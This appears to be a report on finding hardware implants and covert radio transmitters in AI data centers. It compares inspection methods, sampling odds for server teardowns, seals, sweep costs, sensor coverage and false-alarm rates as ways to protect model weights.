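X-rays work best on cables, power supplies and circuit boards. They are less reliable on AI accelerators, many of which use an advanced packaging method called CoWoS that stacks processors and memory close together. *Design Guidelines for In-line X-ray Inspection in Advanced Packaging Technology* (2026) reports that materials of similar density are hard to tell apart, scattered radiation adds noise, and one layer can obscure another. These problems make inspection slower and more expensive. The paper proposes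 designing packages to suit X-ray inspection, but that won't help a company that already owns the chips.

Cameras are faster. *RefDiffNet* (2026) describes many systems that compare a photograph of a circuit board with one of a defect-free board. Some of them check whether components are missing, misplaced or incorrect, so they might also detect an extra chip. But they are designed to catch manufacturing faults, which nobody has tried to disguise. Cameras also can't capture anything under a heat sink or in a board's inner layers.

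Weighing is the cheapest check, but it works poorly on a whole server. A 10-gram implant would add only 0.05 percent to a 20-kilogram server, and ordinary differences in screws, cables and heat-sink paste might hide it. The same implant would add more than 1 percent to a 700-gram drive. Weighing therefore makes more sense for individual parts, though a spy could still defeat it by removing as much material as the implant adds.

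An electrical fingerprint can reveal parts that a camera can't see. Every board has a network of conductors that carries power to its chips. The network has a capacitance C and an inductance L, and in the simplest case it resonates at the frequency

f = 1 / (2π√(LC))

A chip connected to the network changes both slightly. If an implant raises the capacitance by 1 percent, the resonance falls by about 0.5 percent, or 1.2 MHz for a resonance at 234 MHz. To measure this, an instrument sends weak signals at many frequencies into the board and records what comes back. The operator then compares the resulting curve with curves from genuine boards.

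Zhu and colleagues tested boards with the power off. They built five genuine copies of a small Arduino computer board and five with added malicious circuits, and identified all ten correctly. They needed to measure at several points, because measuring at a single point was only 62 to 91 percent accurate, depending on its location. They also bought seven PC motherboards from two production lines and could tell the lines apart, although the only difference they found was one transistor.

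That sensitivity can cause false alarms, because the method distinguished boards from two legitimate production lines. On another type of board, two genuine boards from different batches sometimes differed more from each other than a genuine board did from one with a recycled chip. Untampered servers could therefore look suspicious if their manufacturer changed the supplier of a single part. Zhu and colleagues recommend keeping a separate reference for each batch. Their method can miss an implant that doesn't draw power from the board's power network, and it isn't designed to detect changes inside a chip.

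Trustworthy references are hard to get because a factory that the buyer trusts has to make them. In *Parasitic Circus*, Safa, Schaumont and Tajik (2024) tried to avoid the need for them by simulating the correct curve from the board's design files. They tested one board design of their own and used extra capacitors in place of an implant. In one test, adding two capacitors raised the difference score from about 21 to 60. In the hardest case, the board was missing one capacitor from a different power circuit than the one they measured. It scored 33 and a genuine board scored 30, which leaves almost no room for ordinary variation.

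An operator can also record how a chip's power use changes while it runs a standard task. In *Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection for Semiconductor Supply Chain Integrity at Scale*, Thummala, Winton and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network on 1,600 recordings of a microcontroller encrypting data with its normal software. They then installed altered software and made 2,000 more recordings. The network flagged 93.2 percent of these at a threshold meant to give false alarms on 1 percent of normal recordings.

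Their paper describes this as detecting 93.2 percent of tampered devices, but all the recordings came from one microcontroller in one session. They don't show whether the network would mistake normal differences between two untampered chips for tampering. The network caught nearly every recording when the altered software added a delay, but only 53 percent when the software changed a single bit of the output, and none when it contained a hidden command that the standard task never used.

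Sensors built into the chip might reach places that outside instruments can't. *ChipletQuake* (2025) uses circuits on one piece of silicon to check the electrical properties of its neighbors and of the layer that connects them. A chipmaker has to include such sensors in the design, and the buyer has to trust the chipmaker.

### How many servers to open

Taking a server apart is the most thorough check, but a company can afford to do it to only a small sample. Suppose a fraction p of the servers contain implants, and inspectors choose n servers at random and always recognize an implant when they see one. MIRI gives the chance of finding at least one:

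P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a fraction p of the servers have implants and inspectors pick n servers at random, the chance that every server in the sample is clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. If one server in 1,000 has an implant, inspectors need to check about 3,000 servers for a 95 percent chance of finding one. Ten teardowns give the same chance only if about 26 percent of the servers have implants.

The formula treats each choice as independent, which works when the sample is a small part of the hall. It fails for a single implant in 50,000 servers, where it gives about 150,000 inspections. Inspectors wouldn't open the same server twice, so the chance of finding a lone implant by opening n servers is n/50,000, and they have to check 47,500 to reach 95 percent. The table accounts for this.

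| Servers with implants, out of 50,000 | Inspections for a 95% chance of finding one | Chance that ten teardowns find one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47,500 | 0.02% |
| 5 | 22,500 | 0.1% |
| 50 (one in 1,000) | 2,900 | 1% |
| 500 (1%) | 300 | 10% |
| 5,000 (10%) | 29 | 65% |
| 13,000 (26%) | 10 | 95% |

MIRI considers destroying ten racks at a time, which improves the odds because its example racks hold 18 servers each, or 180 in total. If one server in 1,000 had an implant, inspecting 180 servers would give about a 16 percent chance of finding one. The chance would be lower if the altered servers had arrived together and ended up in the same few racks.

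These figures also assume perfect inspections. If one in 1,000 servers has an implant and inspectors recognize an implant only half the time, they need about 6,000 inspections instead of 3,000 to find one. If there is only one implant, checking every server once would give only a 50 percent chance of finding it. Repeating a check that looks in the wrong place, like the X-rays of typewriter motors in 1978, doesn't help.

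Random sampling is therefore a poor way to find a single carefully placed implant, although the prospect of a search may still deter an insider. A company can do better by first checking the machines a spy would most want to bug. If 500 servers hold encryption keys or control the rest of the hall, inspectors can open all 500, but an implant could still be in one of the other 49,500. MIRI notes that a modern AI rack has enough memory for more than two copies of even the largest models, so any rack that answers users' requests could be worth bugging.

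Teardowns are much better at finding an alteration that affects a whole production run. If a factory has added the same implant to every board, examining one board is enough, provided that inspectors recognize the implant. Comparing the boards with one another would not reveal it, because they would all match. Comparison works well when one board differs from thousands of unaltered ones. A company that wants to guard against both kinds of alteration needs to tear down at least one server from each batch and compare the rest with it.

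### Inspection at delivery, seals and repairs

Searching a working data hall is hard partly because someone could have put an implant in any server at any time. If a company checks each server when it arrives and then controls who opens it, inspectors have far fewer machines to search.

A company that replaces its 50,000 servers every five years receives 10,000 a year, or about 40 each working day, and can test them before they hold any secrets. If every server gets a quick test, the chance of finding a lone implant equals the test's detection rate. If the 93.2 percent rate that Thummala and colleagues measured held for complete servers, testing all 50,000 would be about as likely to find the implant as tearing down 46,600 chosen at random. Nobody has shown that it would hold, but even a test that caught half of all implants would be far more likely to find one than ten teardowns.

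Thummala and colleagues propose using such a test to decide which parts to examine more closely, since detailed X-ray scans and destructive analysis take days to weeks per device. At a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, receiving 40 servers a day would produce about two suspect servers a week, which a laboratory could handle. A company filling a new hall in six months would receive about 400 servers a day and have around 20 suspects a week, so it might have to plan the inspections before ordering the servers.

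Seals help preserve the result of an inspection. Before sending the replacement equipment to Moscow, NSA staff X-rayed and disassembled every item to have a record for later comparison. They coated some components with a material that would reveal tampering and packed the equipment in plastic bags that the Soviet Union couldn't copy. The staples in the outer wrapping had microscopic markings. Light sensors in the trailers recorded when anyone opened the doors. As far as the NSA knows, the Soviets didn't touch any of the equipment.

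These precautions addressed the most likely way for implants to get in. Maneki writes that Soviet intelligence officers probably installed the implants while Soviet customs had the typewriters, and NSA engineers estimated that a skilled technician could do it in half an hour. In 1988 the State Department built a facility to inspect and package office equipment before shipping it overseas.

Seals work only if people use them properly. In 1984 an NSA chemist visited a US Navy ship and asked how the crew stored its encryption keys, which came in a tamper-proof canister inside a plastic bag. The man in charge said the bags were great for storing fish bait. He had taken all the keys out of the canister at once, which removed the protection.

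A seal also protects whatever is already inside, including an implant from the factory. MIRI suggests casting inspectors' own equipment in clear resin filled with reflective particles and recording the particles' pattern, but notes that this reveals only tampering after manufacture. Servers can't be encased in resin because they need air, cables and repairs, so a company would have to seal their cases instead. At 10 seconds per seal, one person could check 50,000 in about 140 hours.

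Electronic seals can raise an alarm as soon as someone opens or probes a case. The radio-based system in *Anti-Tamper Radio* detected needles entering a running server during a 10-day test. In *Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection*, Shaygan Tabar, Elders-Boll and colleagues (2025) pushed a needle 0.3 millimeters wide into one desktop computer's case at 250 positions. They detected it at every position with signals spanning 7 GHz, but missed it at 77.2 percent of positions with signals spanning only 20 MHz. Adding a programmable reflector inside the case reduced the misses. With random reflector settings at one frequency, they missed the needle at between 36 and 70 percent of positions. A needle is much harder to detect than a technician's hand or a new circuit board, so a cheaper system might be good enough. But a data hall would need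 thousands of these systems, and their signals could interfere with radio monitoring.

Technicians still have to break seals to make repairs, and a repair is a good opportunity to add an implant. If technicians open 20 servers a day, inspectors can check those 20 before they go back into service, while the seals protect the others. Spare parts need the same protection, because a spy could swap a genuine part in storage for one that looks identical. Thummala and colleagues warn that replacement parts can be harder to trace to their origin than the original parts, and that legitimate reprogramming during a repair can hide an unauthorized change.

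Good records also help after someone finds an implant. The FBI tried to learn where the 16 bugged typewriters had stood and who had used them, but the State Department routinely destroyed its inventory records every two years. A data center that logs every part's serial number and everyone who opens each server could trace an implant to a supplier, shipment or repair. Inspectors could then open all the other servers with the same history instead of choosing at random from the whole hall.

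## What covering a whole facility costs in sensors, staff and false alarms

Inspectors need time to open servers even when they know which ones to check, and permanent sensors need staff to answer their alarms. An example hall for comparing the costs covers 20,000 square feet (about 1,900 square meters) and holds 10,000 servers in about 560 racks of 18. At MIRI's figure of $4 million a rack, the racks cost about $2.2 billion. If each server has four accelerators, the hall has 40,000. IAPS describes AI clusters with hundreds of thousands of chips, so a campus might need ten such halls.

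Most published prices come from companies that sell sweeps or sensors, and none is for a data hall with its servers running.

### Hours and prices for a sweep

QCC Global, which sells sweeps, estimates in *How long will a counter surveillance inspection take?* that four or five people need two full days to sweep 10 to 15 meeting rooms, two audiovisual conference rooms and six offices. With eight-hour days, that is roughly 3 to 4.5 person-hours per room. Another vendor, ComSec LLC, estimates three to four hours for 2,000 square feet but doesn't give a team size. At that rate, one team would need 30 to 40 hours for the hall and about two months for ten halls.

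*How Much Do TSCM Bug Sweeps Cost* (Murray, 2021) puts adequate coverage of a corporate headquarters at $30,000 to $50,000 a quarter. An undated page from his firm, Murray Associates, *How much do TSCM bug sweeps cost?*, gives $15,000 to $30,000. By this vendor's figures, a year of quarterly sweeps would cost between $60,000 and $200,000. The US Government Accountability Office may be paying less. In March 2026 it signed an agreement for sweeps and security assessments with a ceiling of $177,000 for a base period and four optional extensions, according to Federal Compass' *TECHNICAL SURVEILLANCE COUNTERMEASURES (TSCM) AND FACILITY SECURITY ASSESSMENT SERVICES (FSAS)*. If each period lasts a year, the ceiling averages about $35,000 a year.

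Murray Associates treats data centers as a special case and lists no price for them, but it prices a sweep of an average American home at $1,500 to $6,000. If that home has 2,000 square feet, the same rate per square foot would put a 20,000-square-foot hall at $15,000 to $60,000. This is probably too low, because the firm says commercial sweeps need more expertise and better instruments.

All these estimates assume an ordinary amount of electronic equipment, and both QCC Global and ComSec warn that more equipment takes longer. A modern car may be a better comparison for a server rack. Turner (2026) writes in *VEHICLE INSPECTION PROTOCOLS* that a high-risk inspection of one vehicle, which may have 600 sensors, can easily take 24 to 48 hours of work. Turner trains sweep operators and develops software for them, so this is a vendor's figure too. If a rack took as long, each server would take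 1.3 to 2.7 hours and the whole hall 13,000 to 27,000 hours. One specialist working 1,800 hours a year would need 7 to 15 years.

### Which steps stop the servers

Teams can divide up the search of ceilings, raised floors and cable trays while the servers keep running. Several operators can also do the radio survey at once, each in a different aisle, but they all have to finish it before anyone switches on an NLJD. Turner describes a trainee who used one too early on a vehicle. The hidden transmitter could detect the instrument and shut itself down, which left no signal for the trainee's radio survey to find. In a data hall, one team that switched on an NLJD early could spoil the survey for all the others.

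Testing a network cable with a reflectometer usually requires unplugging it, which disconnects the server at the other end. Opening a server, X-raying it or taking its electrical fingerprint requires switching it off.

The price of the hardware gives a rough cost for the lost computing time. A $4 million rack that lasts five years costs about $91 an hour, whether or not it is running. This excludes the building and any lost revenue. If inspectors work in shifts and keep each rack out of service for 24 to 48 hours, the lost time costs $2,200 to $4,400 per rack. For all the racks, the total is $1.2 million to $2.4 million, or about 0.1 percent of their price at most. A specialist who charges more than $91 an hour costs more per hour than the idle rack.

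The cost rises sharply if removing one rack interrupts a training job that uses the whole hall, because an idle hall wastes about $51,000 an hour. A company that inspects racks in rotation needs either spare racks or software that can keep the job running without the missing one. Switching off every server for an hour would make the radio survey easier, but it would also cost about $51,000 and stop any implant that draws its power from a server from transmitting.

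### How many sensors a hall needs

Vendors' figures for the area each sensor covers differ by a factor of ten, partly because detecting a device takes fewer sensors than locating it. Extreme Networks' *IDS versus Location Tracking*, part of a manual for wireless intrusion detection, recommends one sensor in a 10,000-square-foot office for detection alone, but at least three per floor plan to locate devices. Bastille's *Sensor Arrays* gives 1,800 to 3,300 square feet per fixed sensor. Bastille says elsewhere that its portable five-sensor kit covers up to 5,000 square feet, or 1,000 per sensor.

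| Vendor's figure | Sensors for the 20,000-square-foot hall |
|---|---|
| Extreme Networks, detection only | 2 |
| Extreme Networks, locating devices | at least 3 |
| Bastille, fixed sensors | 7 to 12 |
| Bastille, portable kits | 20 |

By Bastille's figures, a campus of ten halls would need 70 to 120 fixed sensors. None of the vendors says that its sensor spacing works among metal racks, so a buyer should treat these numbers as minimums until a test in the hall confirms them.

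Public contracts give totals but no price per sensor. *Bastille Cellular Detection System and Annual Software Subscription* (2022), an official award notice, records a $1,408,769 contract for a site in Virginia but doesn't give the area or the number of sensors. A US Army intelligence brigade paid $59,000 for phone detectors in August 2024, according to Federal Compass' *WALLHOUND-PRO SYSTEM CELL PHONE DETECTORS*, which doesn't give the number of units. CRFS says in a 2018 brochure that its customers found the cost much lower than they expected, but it gives no price.

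Even so, the equipment looks cheap next to what it protects. If the Virginia contract covered only one hall, it would cost about 0.06 percent of the price of the racks. Buyers also pay for services. The Defense Information Systems Agency's request for a complete system includes a site survey, installation, testing and training, according to Govly's *DISA Market Research for Turnkey Wireless Intrusion Detection System (WIDS)* (2026).

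### Seventeen petabytes a day

Storing all the data could cost a company far more than the sensors. Berkeley Nucleonics, which sells receivers, calculates that recording 40 GHz of spectrum continuously produces about 17 petabytes a day. A slice 100 MHz wide takes 43.2 terabytes a day, and 40 GHz contains 400 such slices. Each day, one location would fill about 860 drives of 20 terabytes each, and twelve locations would produce about 200 petabytes. The Defense Information Systems Agency wants to monitor a much narrower range, 70 MHz to 6 GHz, which would still produce about 2.6 petabytes a day at each location.

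Systems therefore reduce the data in stages. The receiver measures the spectrum continuously but discards most of the samples. When it detects a signal, the software writes a record of about 300 bytes with the signal's frequency, bandwidth and timing. If the record isn't enough to identify the signal, the system also saves a short extract of the original samples. In Berkeley Nucleonics' example, an extract covering 48 milliseconds of a 25 MHz slice takes 6 megabytes, about 20,000 times as much as the record. A thousand such extracts a day would take only 6 gigabytes.

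The software has to quickly select what to record. The memory in some of the company's receivers holds about a quarter of a second of a full 100 MHz slice before new samples overwrite the old ones, and anything that doesn't trigger a recording is lost. A data center operator that finds an implant in June can't search for its signal from March unless the signal was unusual enough to trigger a recording then.

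A compromise that needs less storage would be to keep a coarse history of signal power. Suppose the system divides 40 GHz into 400,000 steps of 100 kHz and stores the highest power in each step once a second, at one byte per reading. That takes about 35 gigabytes a day per location. The record would be too coarse to decode messages from, but investigators could use it to check when a frequency first became active.

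### 144 false alarms a day

Telemetry tests need little extra equipment, but a hall runs many of them. Testing 10,000 servers once a minute makes 14.4 million tests a day. If the test wrongly flags one normal reading in 100,000, staff get 144 false alarms a day.

Checking those alarms at 15 minutes each would take 36 hours of work a day, or full shifts for four or five people. A campus of ten halls would need about 45 people a day. Berkeley Nucleonics suggests judging a monitoring system by the operator-hours it takes to confirm each identification. If one real covert transmission a year set off an alarm in the hall, staff would spend about 13,000 hours on false alarms for every real one. At an illustrative $100 an hour, that is $1.3 million a year, nearly the value of the whole Virginia contract.

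If normal scores follow a bell curve, the operator could cut false alarms from 144 a day to one by raising the threshold from 4.3 to 5.3 standard deviations. But the chance of detecting malware that shifts the score by five standard deviations would fall from 77 percent to 39 percent.

Requiring two signs at once can cut false alarms with less loss of sensitivity. The system might raise an alarm only if a server's fan behaves oddly and a receiver picks up an unexplained signal near the same server in the same minute. If N is the number of tests a day, p is the chance that the first sign appears falsely, and c is the chance that the second sign also appears falsely when the first one has, then

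false alarms per day = N × p × c

If the two signs are independent and each appears falsely once in 100,000 tests, the hall gets one false alarm about every two years. The operator could therefore make both tests more sensitive. Even if each sign appeared falsely once in 3,800 tests, the hall would get only about one false alarm a day. But a real transmission has to trigger both tests. If each catches 80 percent of transmissions, independently of the other, together they catch 64 percent.

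Combining measurements loses most of its benefit when their errors share a cause. A new training job can change a server's fan speed, power draw and radio noise in the same minute, so a false reading on one makes a false reading on the others much more likely.

| Chance that the second sign is also false | False alarms per day | Reduction from 144 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 (independent) | 0.0014 | 100,000-fold |
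| 0.1% | 0.14 | 1,000-fold |
| 1% | 1.4 | 100-fold |
| 10% | 14 | 10-fold |
| 50% | 72 | 2-fold |

A correlation that sounds modest can therefore greatly increase the number of false alarms. If the second sign is false in one out of ten cases where the first is false, the hall gets 10,000 times as many false alarms as it would if the signs were independent.

Requiring repeated detections also fails to screen out interference that lasts from one look to the next. In Berkeley Nucleonics' example, a receiver checks 400,000 frequency steps every second and is allowed only one false alarm an hour. With a single look, the threshold has to be 6.1 standard deviations above the noise. If the system requires three detections in five looks, 3.3 is enough. The calculation assumes that the noise changes randomly between looks, but a faulty power supply that emits radio noise for five seconds would be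 detected in all five and cause a false alarm.

A better second check on a radio alarm is a record with different causes of error, such as a badge log, which isn't affected by the microwave ovens that can confuse a radio receiver. Epiq Solutions' *Enhancing Cybersecurity Through Continuous Wireless Device Detection*, a vendor's case study, describes a 48-hour trial at a US military base in which sensors located a device with Bluetooth and Wi-Fi entering the secure area at one in the morning. The security officer then used the badge records to identify the person who had brought it in.

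The figure of 144 alarms a day also holds only if errors occur independently. A worn fan can trigger an alarm every minute, or 1,440 a day from one server. Ten worn fans would produce 100 times the original estimate. A software update could also trigger alarms on thousands of servers at once. The monitoring system has to group such alarms into one case, and somebody has to check that the update explains the alarm on every server in the group, since malware may have spread to some of them.

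### Radios that belong in the building

Some alarms are correct but still waste time. CRFS reports in *ENSURING RF SPECTRUM SECURITY AT A HIGHLY SECURE FACILITY* that its system detected an unauthorized device at an intelligence agency as soon as staff switched the system on, but the device turned out to be harmless. Nguyen and colleagues point out that even a forgotten phone costs a secure facility money, because staff have to examine it and may have to leave more important duties to do so.

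A company can prevent many of these alarms by listing the legitimate radios in advance. In and around a data hall they might include:

- wireless temperature, humidity and leak sensors
- battery-powered door locks and badge readers
- guards' two-way radios and technicians' headsets and barcode scanners
- pacemakers, hearing aids and motorized wheelchairs
- phones, watches and laptops in neighboring offices, where staff may use them
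- contractors' phones, temporary networks and test equipment
- tire-pressure sensors and keyless locks on delivery vehicles
- radios that manufacturers build into servers and other equipment

The list must record each device's owner, location and expected pattern, and somebody has to update it when a contractor leaves or a sensor fails. If every rack had one wireless temperature sensor, the baseline would include 560 transmitters, not counting phones. Wired sensors avoid this problem. CRFS also recommends receivers on the outside of the building, so the system can ignore signals from the street.

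Epiq Solutions says monitors that measure only radio energy overwhelm their users with false alarms. Like Bastille, it sells signal decoding as the remedy, but decoding doesn't cover custom transmitters.

### Where to concentrate the effort

Murray Associates advises customers to rank their rooms by sensitivity, have the team start with the most sensitive, and stop once a level turns out to be clean. This saves money, but it assumes that spies always bug the most valuable room first. A spy may prefer an unlocked cable cupboard to a guarded boardroom, so a clean boardroom is weak evidence that the cupboard is clean. The firm says its radio inspection covers the remaining floor area by default, but that inspection can detect only devices that transmit during the visit.

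Entrances need few sensors, and most forgotten phones come in there. A radio sensor at an entrance mainly misses phones that are switched off. Tiny or built-in wireless devices can also pass a checkpoint, especially when they are off, according to *Bastille Networks, Inc*, a catalogue page from the US Defense Innovation Unit. The National Security Agency asked the unit for a network of sensors inside its facilities partly for this reason. Checks at the staff entrance also won't catch malware, or an implant that arrives inside a new server at the loading dock.

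During construction, walls and ceilings are still open and the building holds no secrets. Bastille, a sensor vendor, says in *How the U.S. Government Can Benefit From Commercial Data Center Security Practices* (2026) that commercial operators monitor radio signals through construction and commissioning, and that Oracle uses its sensors across its AI data centers, but it doesn't say what they found. Four of Bastille's portable kits would cover the hall by the company's figures, and each takes less than two hours to set up. With so many contractors' phones on the site, a physical search before the ceilings close may be more useful than the sensors. Neither a search nor monitoring during construction protects against devices brought in after the building opens, and the sensors also miss any device that doesn't transmit until then.

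A repair room has a steady supply of servers that are already switched off, so inspecting them there takes up no extra computing time. If technicians repair four servers a day and each takes two hours to inspect, one specialist can check them all. The room is also small enough to shield. Turner reports that field operators missed a video transmitter inside a car's tailgate because of other 2.4 GHz signals in the area, but that it showed up inside a shielded tent. Inspecting only in the repair room misses every server that never breaks down, including any that arrived with an implant and works perfectly.

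Published sweep prices apply without adjustment only to offices and conference rooms. A company can protect the rooms where its researchers and executives talk for $60,000 to $200,000 a year, but that spending does not protect the data hall.

Rooms that hold encryption keys are the best place for the expensive methods. Suppose 100 of the 10,000 servers store keys or control access to the others. Testing only those servers every minute, at one error in 100,000, produces 1.4 false alarms a day instead of 144, few enough for one person to investigate properly. Inspectors could open all 100 in about 130 to 270 hours at Turner's pace. The company could also put a receiver close to each rack, which it could hardly do for the whole hall. The other 9,900 servers would still have model weights in memory, and a fast transmitter in any of their racks could send those weights out without using the keys.
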